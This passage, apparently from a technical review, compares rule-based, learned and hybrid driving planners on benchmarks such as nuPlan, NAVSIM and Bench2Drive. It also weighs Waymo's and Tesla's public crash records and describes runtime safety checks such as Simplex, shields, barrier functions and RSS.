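However, the test conditions favoured the rule-based planner. Every planner received perfect information about nearby objects and a detailed map. PDM-Closed selected its trajectories with a score much like the one nuPlan used to judge them, and the vehicles that reacted to it also followed IDM. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes. The result was good evidence against the imitation learners of 2023, which researchers had usually compared only with one another, but weaker evidence that rules would work on a real road.

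### Learned planners catch up on nuPlan

By 2026, learned planners had surpassed PDM-Closed in some settings. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compared several planners on Val14 and on interPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Val14, recorded traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
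| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

FlowDrive imitates human drivers but performs worse than rule-based planning, especially when other vehicles react to it. GIGAFLOW learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without any nuPlan recordings. This let it learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, which plain imitation does not allow.

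The planner in *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's driving team, has an even larger lead over the rules. This planner, DriveRL, started with random network weights and trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. It averaged 93.0 over six nuPlan settings, or 93.6 when it also searched through a few possible actions before choosing one. PDM-Closed averages 84.5 over the same settings, according to *ExecDiffuser* (2026). The Xiaomi team reports that DriveRL beat earlier methods in all six settings, so Mosaic may no longer lead on Val14, but these are the company's own results.

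The nine-point gap also exaggerates how far rule-based planners in general have fallen behind. PDM-Closed loses most of its points on Test14-hard, where it scores 65.1 and 75.2 with the two kinds of traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) points out that researchers built this set from scenarios in which PDM-Closed does poorly. Another rule-based planner, which samples many smooth curves around the route and picks the collision-free one with the lowest penalty, scored 75.3 and 79.3 on the same set. *MISTY* (2026), a hybrid that generates proposals with a network and selects among them with rules like those of PDM-Closed, scored higher still, at 80.3 and 82.2.

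DriveRL also depends on its designers' judgement about good driving, which they put into the training objective instead of the planner. They wrote a reward with penalties for serious safety events, a bonus for reaching the goal, and a combined score for safety, traffic rules and comfort.

A higher overall score doesn't always mean fewer collisions. *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) breaks down planners' scores on a smaller version of Val14 with recorded traffic. CarPlanner, which learned from reward, scored 91.5 overall, and PDM-Closed scored 91.2. But PDM-Closed had the better collision score, 97.0 against 96.4. CarPlanner came out ahead because it made more progress along the route, which would be a poor reason to switch to it in a safety-critical system.

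Mosaic's results also show that driving quality can improve without safety improving. At each step, Mosaic takes one proposal from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive with post-processing, rejects any predicted to cause a collision, and selects the better of the rest. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, and Mosaic caused 16. But with Mosaic's stricter collision check and stronger emergency brake, the individual planners caused 15 and 17, so combining them improved the driving score but did not reduce collisions.

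Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that began when a crash was already unavoidable. They attributed another four to noisy object data or the assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. It is therefore now hard to use Val14 to show that one planner is safer than another.

Hybrids have their clearest lead on interPlan. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive both lost more than half of their Val14 score there, so neither written rules nor learned behaviour coped well with the distribution shift. In the ten scenarios with a jaywalking pedestrian, PDM-Closed scored 53.6, FlowDrive with post-processing 78.4 and Mosaic 86.2. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but they are closer to the example of the child behind the van than most of nuPlan is, and the learned proposals were clearly useful in them.

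### Replacing one part of UniAD

In nuPlan, planners receive perfect object data, so the test doesn't measure how well they handle the errors of a real perception system. UniAD, introduced in 2023, is an end-to-end network that starts from camera images but still has recognisable parts that track objects, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied. These parts pass learned features to a planner, so training for better plans can change what they pass on. A final step moves the planned path away from areas predicted to be occupied.

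Engineers can read UniAD's intermediate outputs, such as its list of tracked objects. Later designs keep readable intermediate outputs, but VAD represents lanes and vehicles as lines and points instead of a dense grid, and PARA-Drive runs its modules in parallel instead of in sequence. Guan and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety and debugging than to ask whether a system is modular or end-to-end.

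Because UniAD has these interfaces, Look could replace its planner and leave everything else unchanged. He tested 16 textbook planners on HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from wherever the car goes. Each planner received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, but no detailed map. All of them sent their plans to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

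UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8. It searches for a path around obstacles that a car could physically follow, then optimises the speed and steering along it. UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD had detected enough to avoid the crash, but its learned planner failed to use that information. The textbook planner didn't complete the other 151 runs either, so they don't show whether perception or planning caused the crash. When other cars steered straight at it, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's.

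Look's experiment is the cleanest available comparison of a built-in planner with a learned one, but it has limits. He used the test results to pick the best of 16 planners, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. However, he hadn't tuned any of them on HUGSIM, and a second planner with the same optimiser gained almost as much. All 16 collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but most also drove more slowly and didn't get as far. The added obstacles were all cars, so the test provides little evidence about pedestrians.

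UniAD is also an older system. WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. WA-JEPA uses its own perception, so its higher score doesn't show that its planning is better.

Look also found an exception to the 2023 pattern. On nuScenes, an open-loop benchmark, one of his rule-based planners averaged 0.74 m from the human path, compared with 0.95 m for UniAD's planner. This is partly because the rule-based planners start from the car's measured speed and acceleration, which improves scores on this kind of test. With a strict check of the car's outline, the same rule-based planner collided in 0.14% of cases and UniAD's in 0.53%, but a coarser check reversed the order.

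### Camera-based tests without a rule-based rival

NAVSIM tests planners on real camera images. The system proposes a path, and a simulator follows it for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the newer version of the score:

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

The first four terms cover at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. If any is zero, the score is zero. The terms in brackets cover progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. Progress and time to collision have the same weight, so a path that makes no progress loses as much as one that comes dangerously close to another vehicle.

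On the main test set, which has 12,146 scenarios and uses an older scoring method, DriveZero scored 95.3 and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. DriveZero learned to plan from cameras by copying DriveRL, which has perfect information about the scene, so it never had to imitate a human path. But its designers also trained the part that ranks its proposals to predict NAVSIM-style scores, so the result doesn't show that DriveZero drives more safely than people.

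A network doesn't seem to need visible intermediate parts to score well on this test. In *ReDrive* (2026), a network without explicit perception modules scored 91.0, more than several systems that have them. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports a score of 99.0 for avoiding at-fault collisions, the best among the learned planners it compares. Its planner still lost 1% of the available points to such collisions within four seconds, although the test favours difficult scenes.

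NAVSIM also has a harder set of 450 scenarios, which tests recovery more directly. According to *SV-WAM* (2026), this set uses synthetic images of what the cameras would see after the car strayed from the human driver's path, and all methods score much lower on it. DriveZero scored 57.1, which its designers describe as the best result so far.

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a network called ADT, which had a driving score of 77.9 and successfully completed 55% of the routes. CIL++, an older network that outputs control commands directly, scored 59.5 and completed 26%. Like the NAVSIM results, these results compare learned systems with one another and can't show how a rule-based planner would do with the same cameras.

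Results on the two benchmarks don't always agree. Guan and colleagues report that NAVSIM-style scores predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human path does, but that some systems still rank differently. Scores can also change with the rules for slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that one Bench2Drive scoring method multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time the car goes too slowly, while the more common method reports speed separately and gives the same system a higher score.

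The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every violation. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway.

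## The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla both carry passengers on public roads in cars with nobody at the wheel. People often treat the rivalry between them as a contest between built-in structure and end-to-end learning. Both companies have a commercial interest in making their systems look good, and outsiders can check only some of their claims.

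### What the companies say they run

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a system with three learned parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. It produces a list of objects along with learned features. The second is slower, and Waymo trains it with help from Google's Gemini model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

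Waymo trains the three parts of its driving system jointly, so errors in the final path change what the first two parts pass on. The system also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which engineers use for simulation and checking. A separate onboard layer verifies each path.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* rejects pure end-to-end driving because its failures are hard to explain. But the post also criticizes some hand-built structure, saying that many small modules became unmaintainable and that data should decide what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Waymo still uses detailed maps, which it calls a prior, and a checking layer that is itself partly learned.

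Tesla started with explicit modules and abandoned them. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modules were much easier to debug but that human values were very hard to write as code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him and argues that both sides exaggerate their differences. In the article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and that a network with modules can be trained that way too. If Waymo removed the part that fuses its sensor data, the remaining network would look much like Tesla's. The article suggests that Tesla and Wayve, a startup with a similar approach, may be playing down their systems' modules because investors like a simple story. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

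This is convincing about the learned core of the two systems but less so about the whole car, because Waymo still has lidar, detailed maps and a separate check. The part that might be removed also matters in the case of the child behind the van. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car, and the slower network might respond too late.

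### The insurers' study

The best outside evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024.

Federal rules at the time made companies report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving all companies' automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 159, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

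Over about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
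| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. This figure is based on only two crashes, and with one fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

The mix of cities could also have distorted the total, because about a third of Waymo's miles were in San Francisco, where human drivers crash less often per mile. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the human figure to about 3.84. Waymo's rate is still 67% below that, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference.

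The injury result should be read with more caution. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car that beats that average may still be less safe than an attentive driver. None of the Waymo miles were on freeways, and the researchers left freeways out of the human figures too.

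The study doesn't establish how well Waymo avoids pedestrians. It found one pedestrian crash, a rate 76% below that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. It also found three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, with an equally wide interval. The study mentions a federal investigation of a more recent crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

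Waymo's own figures cover more miles. On its safety website, Waymo has listed 5 injury crashes with pedestrians, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 66. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026. These figures agree with the IIHS study, but the two sources aren't fully independent because IIHS also relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions.

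### Tesla's driverless miles

The IIHS data end before Tesla's robotaxi service began. Tesla launched the service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven more than 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026 and had crashed once every 57,000 miles.

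Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Waymo covers that distance in a day. Human drivers would have about a 35% chance of the same result over that distance, according to a calculation in Live in the Future (2026).

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) relays Tesla's count of 3.1 million miles driven without a safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

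Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The rule may be reasonable for judging who caused a crash, but Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

Brad Munchen, a Tesla critic who writes as Motorhead (2026), gives a less favourable count in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. He found 43 robotaxi crashes in reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Monitors were on board in 19 of them. The other 24 happened in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September, and one of these put someone in hospital.

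Tesla's driverless cars had one injury crash in 2 million miles, a rate of 0.5 per million. With only one crash, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8, which includes both Waymo's rate in the IIHS study (0.28) and the human rate (1.49). Tesla's cars could therefore be as safe as Waymo's or less safe than human drivers.

The total number of crashes is no easier to interpret. Munchen's 24 crashes come to about 12 per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo, but IIHS had already discarded most of Waymo's reports as too minor. Before that step, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. The reports still differ in what they cover. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, which should lower Tesla's count, while Tesla's reports include incidents in car parks, which IIHS tried to exclude.

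Most of Tesla's crashes were also slow. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph across the 43 reports. These speeds are somewhat reassuring about the crashes so far, but they are weak evidence of how the cars would perform on a freeway.

Tesla publishes much larger figures for the supervised software in its customers' cars. These don't show how safe the software would be without a driver, because a human is there to correct its mistakes. Tesla acknowledges that unreported crashes and differences between fleets may skew its comparison with the American average.

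### Two failures that structure did not prevent

Waymo's explicit objects, maps and onboard check didn't prevent two serious kinds of mistake in 2026, both of which led to recalls.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

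If the system never recognises construction zones, no later rule about them can apply. If it recognises one but ranks another hazard above it, the fault lies instead in the planner's priorities. Waymo doesn't state in the filing what its onboard check did, but a check for collisions might well have accepted a path down an empty closed lane. The software update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

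The other recall covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that no one was injured.

Here the car had detected the danger but still made the wrong decision, much as UniAD's planner hit cars that its own perception had detected. Explicit intermediate outputs probably make this kind of failure easier to diagnose, but they don't make the planner respond correctly. Waymo's interim remedy was a cruder form of built-in structure, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed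 the report in May.

These recalls don't show that an end-to-end system would have done better. Waymo drives far more miles than Tesla and uses freeways, so it has had more chances to encounter rare hazards. Tesla also has problems that don't appear in crash counts. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) mentions that NHTSA is examining reports of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools.

### Why the records can't compare the architectures

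If a future study found that Waymo's cars crash half as often as Tesla's on the same streets, the cause might be Waymo's separate modules or its onboard check, but it might equally be lidar, which Tesla doesn't use. A single end-to-end network with lidar might do just as well.

Waymo and Tesla also use remote staff differently. Waymo's can give a car advice, while Tesla's can take over and drive it. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, but none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. In at least four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Counting these crashes against Tesla's network would blame it for a person's driving, but ignoring them would hide that it had needed help. Safety monitors create a similar problem, because a crash that a monitor prevents never enters the record.

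The companies also drive in different places. Waymo's cars use freeways, while Tesla's driverless service stays on slower streets. Even in Austin, where both have operated, the available figures come from different years. The IIHS study covers about 0.6 million driverless miles that Waymo drove there in 2024, while Tesla Mag puts Tesla's figure at 2.1 million for January to October 2026.

Finally, the software changes over time. The IIHS data end a year before Waymo published its description of the jointly trained system, so older designs may have driven many of the miles in the study. Nobody outside the company can tell which version drove which miles.

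### How many miles would be enough

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to measure them. If a fleet has r deaths per mile, and they occur independently, the chance of none in m miles is

e^(−rm)

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when rm is about 3, as in the earlier example of 300,000 crossings without a failure. A fleet therefore needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 death per 100 million miles. If there is one death, it needs about 474 million miles.

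The 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as they were would be expected to have about 1.1 over 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none. Tesla's 3.1 million miles are about 1% of the 300 million.

Comparing two designs takes far more driving. Suppose one has 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles and the other has half as many. Each fleet would need to drive roughly 4.7 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 380,000 miles a day, that would take 34 years. The software would have to stay the same throughout, but Waymo changed its software within weeks for the construction-zone recall.

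Less serious crashes are common enough for researchers to get an answer much sooner, which is how IIHS reached a clear result from 64 of them. They are an imperfect substitute for serious crashes, because a design that prevents many low-speed bumps could still fail to detect a child in the rare case that one runs into the road.

### Data for a fair comparison

Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage. They recommend that every company report its miles by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also recommend a single complete record for each crash that states who or what was in control just before impact, distinguishes remote advice from remote driving, and describes damage and injuries on the same scales as ordinary crash databases. They want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out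 entire crash descriptions. Tesla, for example, withheld the descriptions of four crashes in its test fleet as confidential, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

Those data would let researchers compare companies. To compare architectures, they would also need the software version, sensors and road type for every mile, and a record of each time a remote worker or an onboard check intervened.

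The cleanest test a company could run within its own fleet would be to randomly assign two versions of its software to cars with the same sensors, maps and remote support, and send them over the same routes. To avoid putting a less protected car on the road, Waymo could instead simulate what would have happened if its cars had followed each path that the onboard check rejected. It could then publish how many of the rejections prevented a crash and how many caused needless braking.

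## Fixed safety checks around a learned system

Waymo's onboard check follows a common pattern in which a learned part proposes an action and a separate part accepts, corrects or replaces it. Waymo's check is partly learned, but in the simplest version engineers write the checking part and training never changes it. Nobody then has to prove anything about the learned part, which may have billions of connections. The whole system is safe if the check recognises every unsafe proposal and always has a safe alternative, but both conditions are difficult to meet outside a laboratory.

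### Taking over or blocking an action

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, while a simple, safe controller waits in reserve. A monitor switches between them, and can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). The architecture's original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

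The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. If a delivery robot's backup needs 2 m to stop, switching 1 m from a wall is too late. Engineers therefore calculate in advance a set of states from which the backup will certainly recover, and the monitor switches before the robot leaves that set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that an overly cautious calculation restricts the learned controller. If engineers can prove recovery only from 5 m away, the robot must switch at 5 m even though 2 m would be enough. Their design has several backup controllers and calculates the safe set for the current context while the robot runs. It kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults, and it protected a controller trained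 by imitation.

A shield blocks individual actions instead of taking over control. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. The shield works from the start of training, so the agent doesn't need to cause accidents to learn to avoid them.

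A shield has to check several steps ahead. Suppose a learner controls the inflow valve of a 10-litre tank that must never overflow. The open valve adds 2 litres a minute, and once opened it must stay open for three minutes. Opening it when the tank holds 6 litres does no immediate harm, but the tank will overflow in the third minute if nobody draws any water. The shield therefore stops the learner from opening the valve whenever the tank holds more than 4 litres.

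*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the shield calculation as a game against the environment, in which a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids failure whatever the environment does. In the small grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates a model of the environment and computes the shield once, before training. The original method assumes that engineers already have an abstract model of the environment. That assumption is reasonable for a water tank, but nobody has such a model for a street where a child might run out from behind a van.

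### Slowing down near a boundary

A control barrier function is a gentler kind of check for machines that move continuously. Designers choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot arm, h could be the distance to a glass minus a safety margin. The check allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The arm can then approach the glass only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance. If α is 10 per second, an arm 4 cm from the boundary may approach at up to 40 cm/s, and an arm 1 cm away at up to 10 cm/s. At the boundary it may not approach at all. If the network proposes 30 cm/s at 1 cm, the filter reduces this to 10 cm/s, because it picks the allowed command closest to the proposal.

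*VLSA* (2025) adds a filter of this type, called AEGIS, to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter alters only unsafe actions. However, Jäger and colleagues mention that safety filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

A car's safety check has to include speed and braking as well as distance, because a car can't slow from 20 m/s to 10 m/s instantly.

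### A safe distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driverless cars from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a model that engineers could verify mathematically, because proving safety by test driving would take too many miles. Their best-known rule concerns a car that follows another in the same lane. The minimum safe gap is

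d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes the worst about both drivers. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at up to b_f.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

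| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car covers 20 m/s × 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | −25 m |
| Minimum safe gap | 40.4 m |

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front works by induction. While the gap is safe, the car can drive in any way. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to respond and brake to a stop, so it responds and brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It cannot hit the car in front before the gap next becomes unsafe, when the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified versions of this result for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

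The proof depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², for example because it hits something, the cars may collide. Designers could assume that the front car can stop instantly, but the minimum gap would then be 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values. They promise that a car following RSS won't cause an accident, but it could still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it.

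The proof also assumes that the car measures the gap accurately. Suppose the true gap is 35 m but the perception system measures it as 45 m. The check compares 45 m with 40.4 m and passes. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum that the rule requires, the rear car hits the front car at about 6.6 m/s.

RSS also requires care where visibility is limited, which could make a car slow down beside a parked van before anyone appears. But the car must still recognise that the van is blocking its view. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to correct readings such as the distance to the vehicle ahead before the controller uses them. In its simulations, the corrected readings mostly led to steering similar to that with perfect perception.

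### Fewer collisions, more waiting

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare the same learned system with and without a check. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) attached five hand-written rules to a trained driving network called TFv6. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance like the one in RSS. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

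They tested it on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and the other changes their appearance and arrangement, which isolates the effect of distribution shift.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a rule-based check on the same benchmark with a different driving network. The check scores each proposed path for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress, and rejects those that score too low. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) added a barrier-function filter to a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without disturbing a moving hazard. The table compares each system with and without its check.

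| Check | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Five-rule guard, unfamiliar routes | 6.3% → 3.0% of routes (pedestrians only) | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Path check, all routes | 0.445 → 0.095 per route | 63.4% → 60.0% |
| Barrier filter, robot arm | 65.6% → 27.3% of attempts | 62.9% → 61.4% |

Collisions fell by half or more in every row. Agarwal's measure counts any displacement of the hazard by more than 1 mm, but contact between the robot and the hazard, a stricter measure, also fell from 54% of attempts to 13%. A physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

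A check's effect on task success depends on what the system can do after the check intervenes. The five-rule guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it can't find another route. The share of unfamiliar routes with penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, but success still improved because the guard prevented more crashes than it caused timeouts. On familiar routes, where the network rarely needed correction, success fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. These differences may be somewhat inaccurate because Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded network themselves but took the unguarded network's scores from a public leaderboard.

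A check that only brakes can also make a car less useful. In *AutoAgent0*, adding simple braking based on RSS distances to the driving network lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% on a subset of the routes. The guard on TFv6 may have avoided this because it ignores obstacles that aren't on the planned path and leaves control to the network when the network is already steering around something.

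The full version of *AutoAgent0* uses extra detectors and a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to choose recovery manoeuvres that get a stopped vehicle moving again. The extra detectors reduced collisions to 0.050 per route and raised success to 74%. Adding the recovery manoeuvres increased success to 83.4% but also increased collisions to 0.145 per route, because driving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. A team that looked only at success would choose the full system despite its having nearly three times as many collisions.

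These checks intervene often. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands. In *AutoAgent0*, the check called for a recovery about 54 times per kilometre when the car could only brake, and 20 times when it could also manoeuvre. Each correction can put the machine in a situation its training didn't cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied demonstrations to prepare robots for this. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with a filter covering the gripper, wrist and forearm.

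Perception errors account for some of the remaining collisions. In the test where the hazard moved furthest, Agarwal's robot arm collided in 46% of attempts without a filter, 22.4% with a filter that used cameras and 18.4% with one given the hazard's exact shape and position. In 6 of 624 attempts, the filter guarded against the wrong object because a vision-language model had misnamed the hazard. Learned filters have this problem too. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), they worked more reliably with the true state than with camera images.

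The 18.4% shows that perfect inputs aren't enough either. The filter didn't cover the elbow or upper arm and only approximated how the arm would move. When no command satisfied all the filter's constraints, the software carried out the network's original command, so it lacked the safe alternative that the pattern depends on. Agarwal therefore claims only a measured reduction in collisions, not a guarantee against them.

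Guan and colleagues warn that a safety check can also hide a planner's weaknesses, and can cause rear-end collisions if it brakes too often. They want researchers to report what triggers a check, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort.

### Checking plans written by language models

The recovery system in *AutoAgent0* applies the same pattern to a language model. The model picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the left, and a formula turns it into a path. If the rule-based check rejects the path, the model receives the reasons and revises its choice. Without this feedback, but with the same number of model calls, the success rate fell from 83.4% to 77.3%, although collisions also fell slightly, to 0.125 per route.

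Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a general case for this arrangement in their 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that a language model can't reliably make plans or check its own, but is good at suggesting candidates. They proposed that an external checker test each candidate and send the model any errors it finds, until a candidate passes.

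Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. In Blocks World, a standard test, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up block A only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of A. The checker starts from the initial arrangement, applies the actions in order, and stops at the first one whose preconditions don't hold. If C is on top of A and the plan begins with "pick up A", the checker reports that A isn't clear. If every action is possible and the final arrangement meets the goal, the plan is valid regardless of who or what wrote it.

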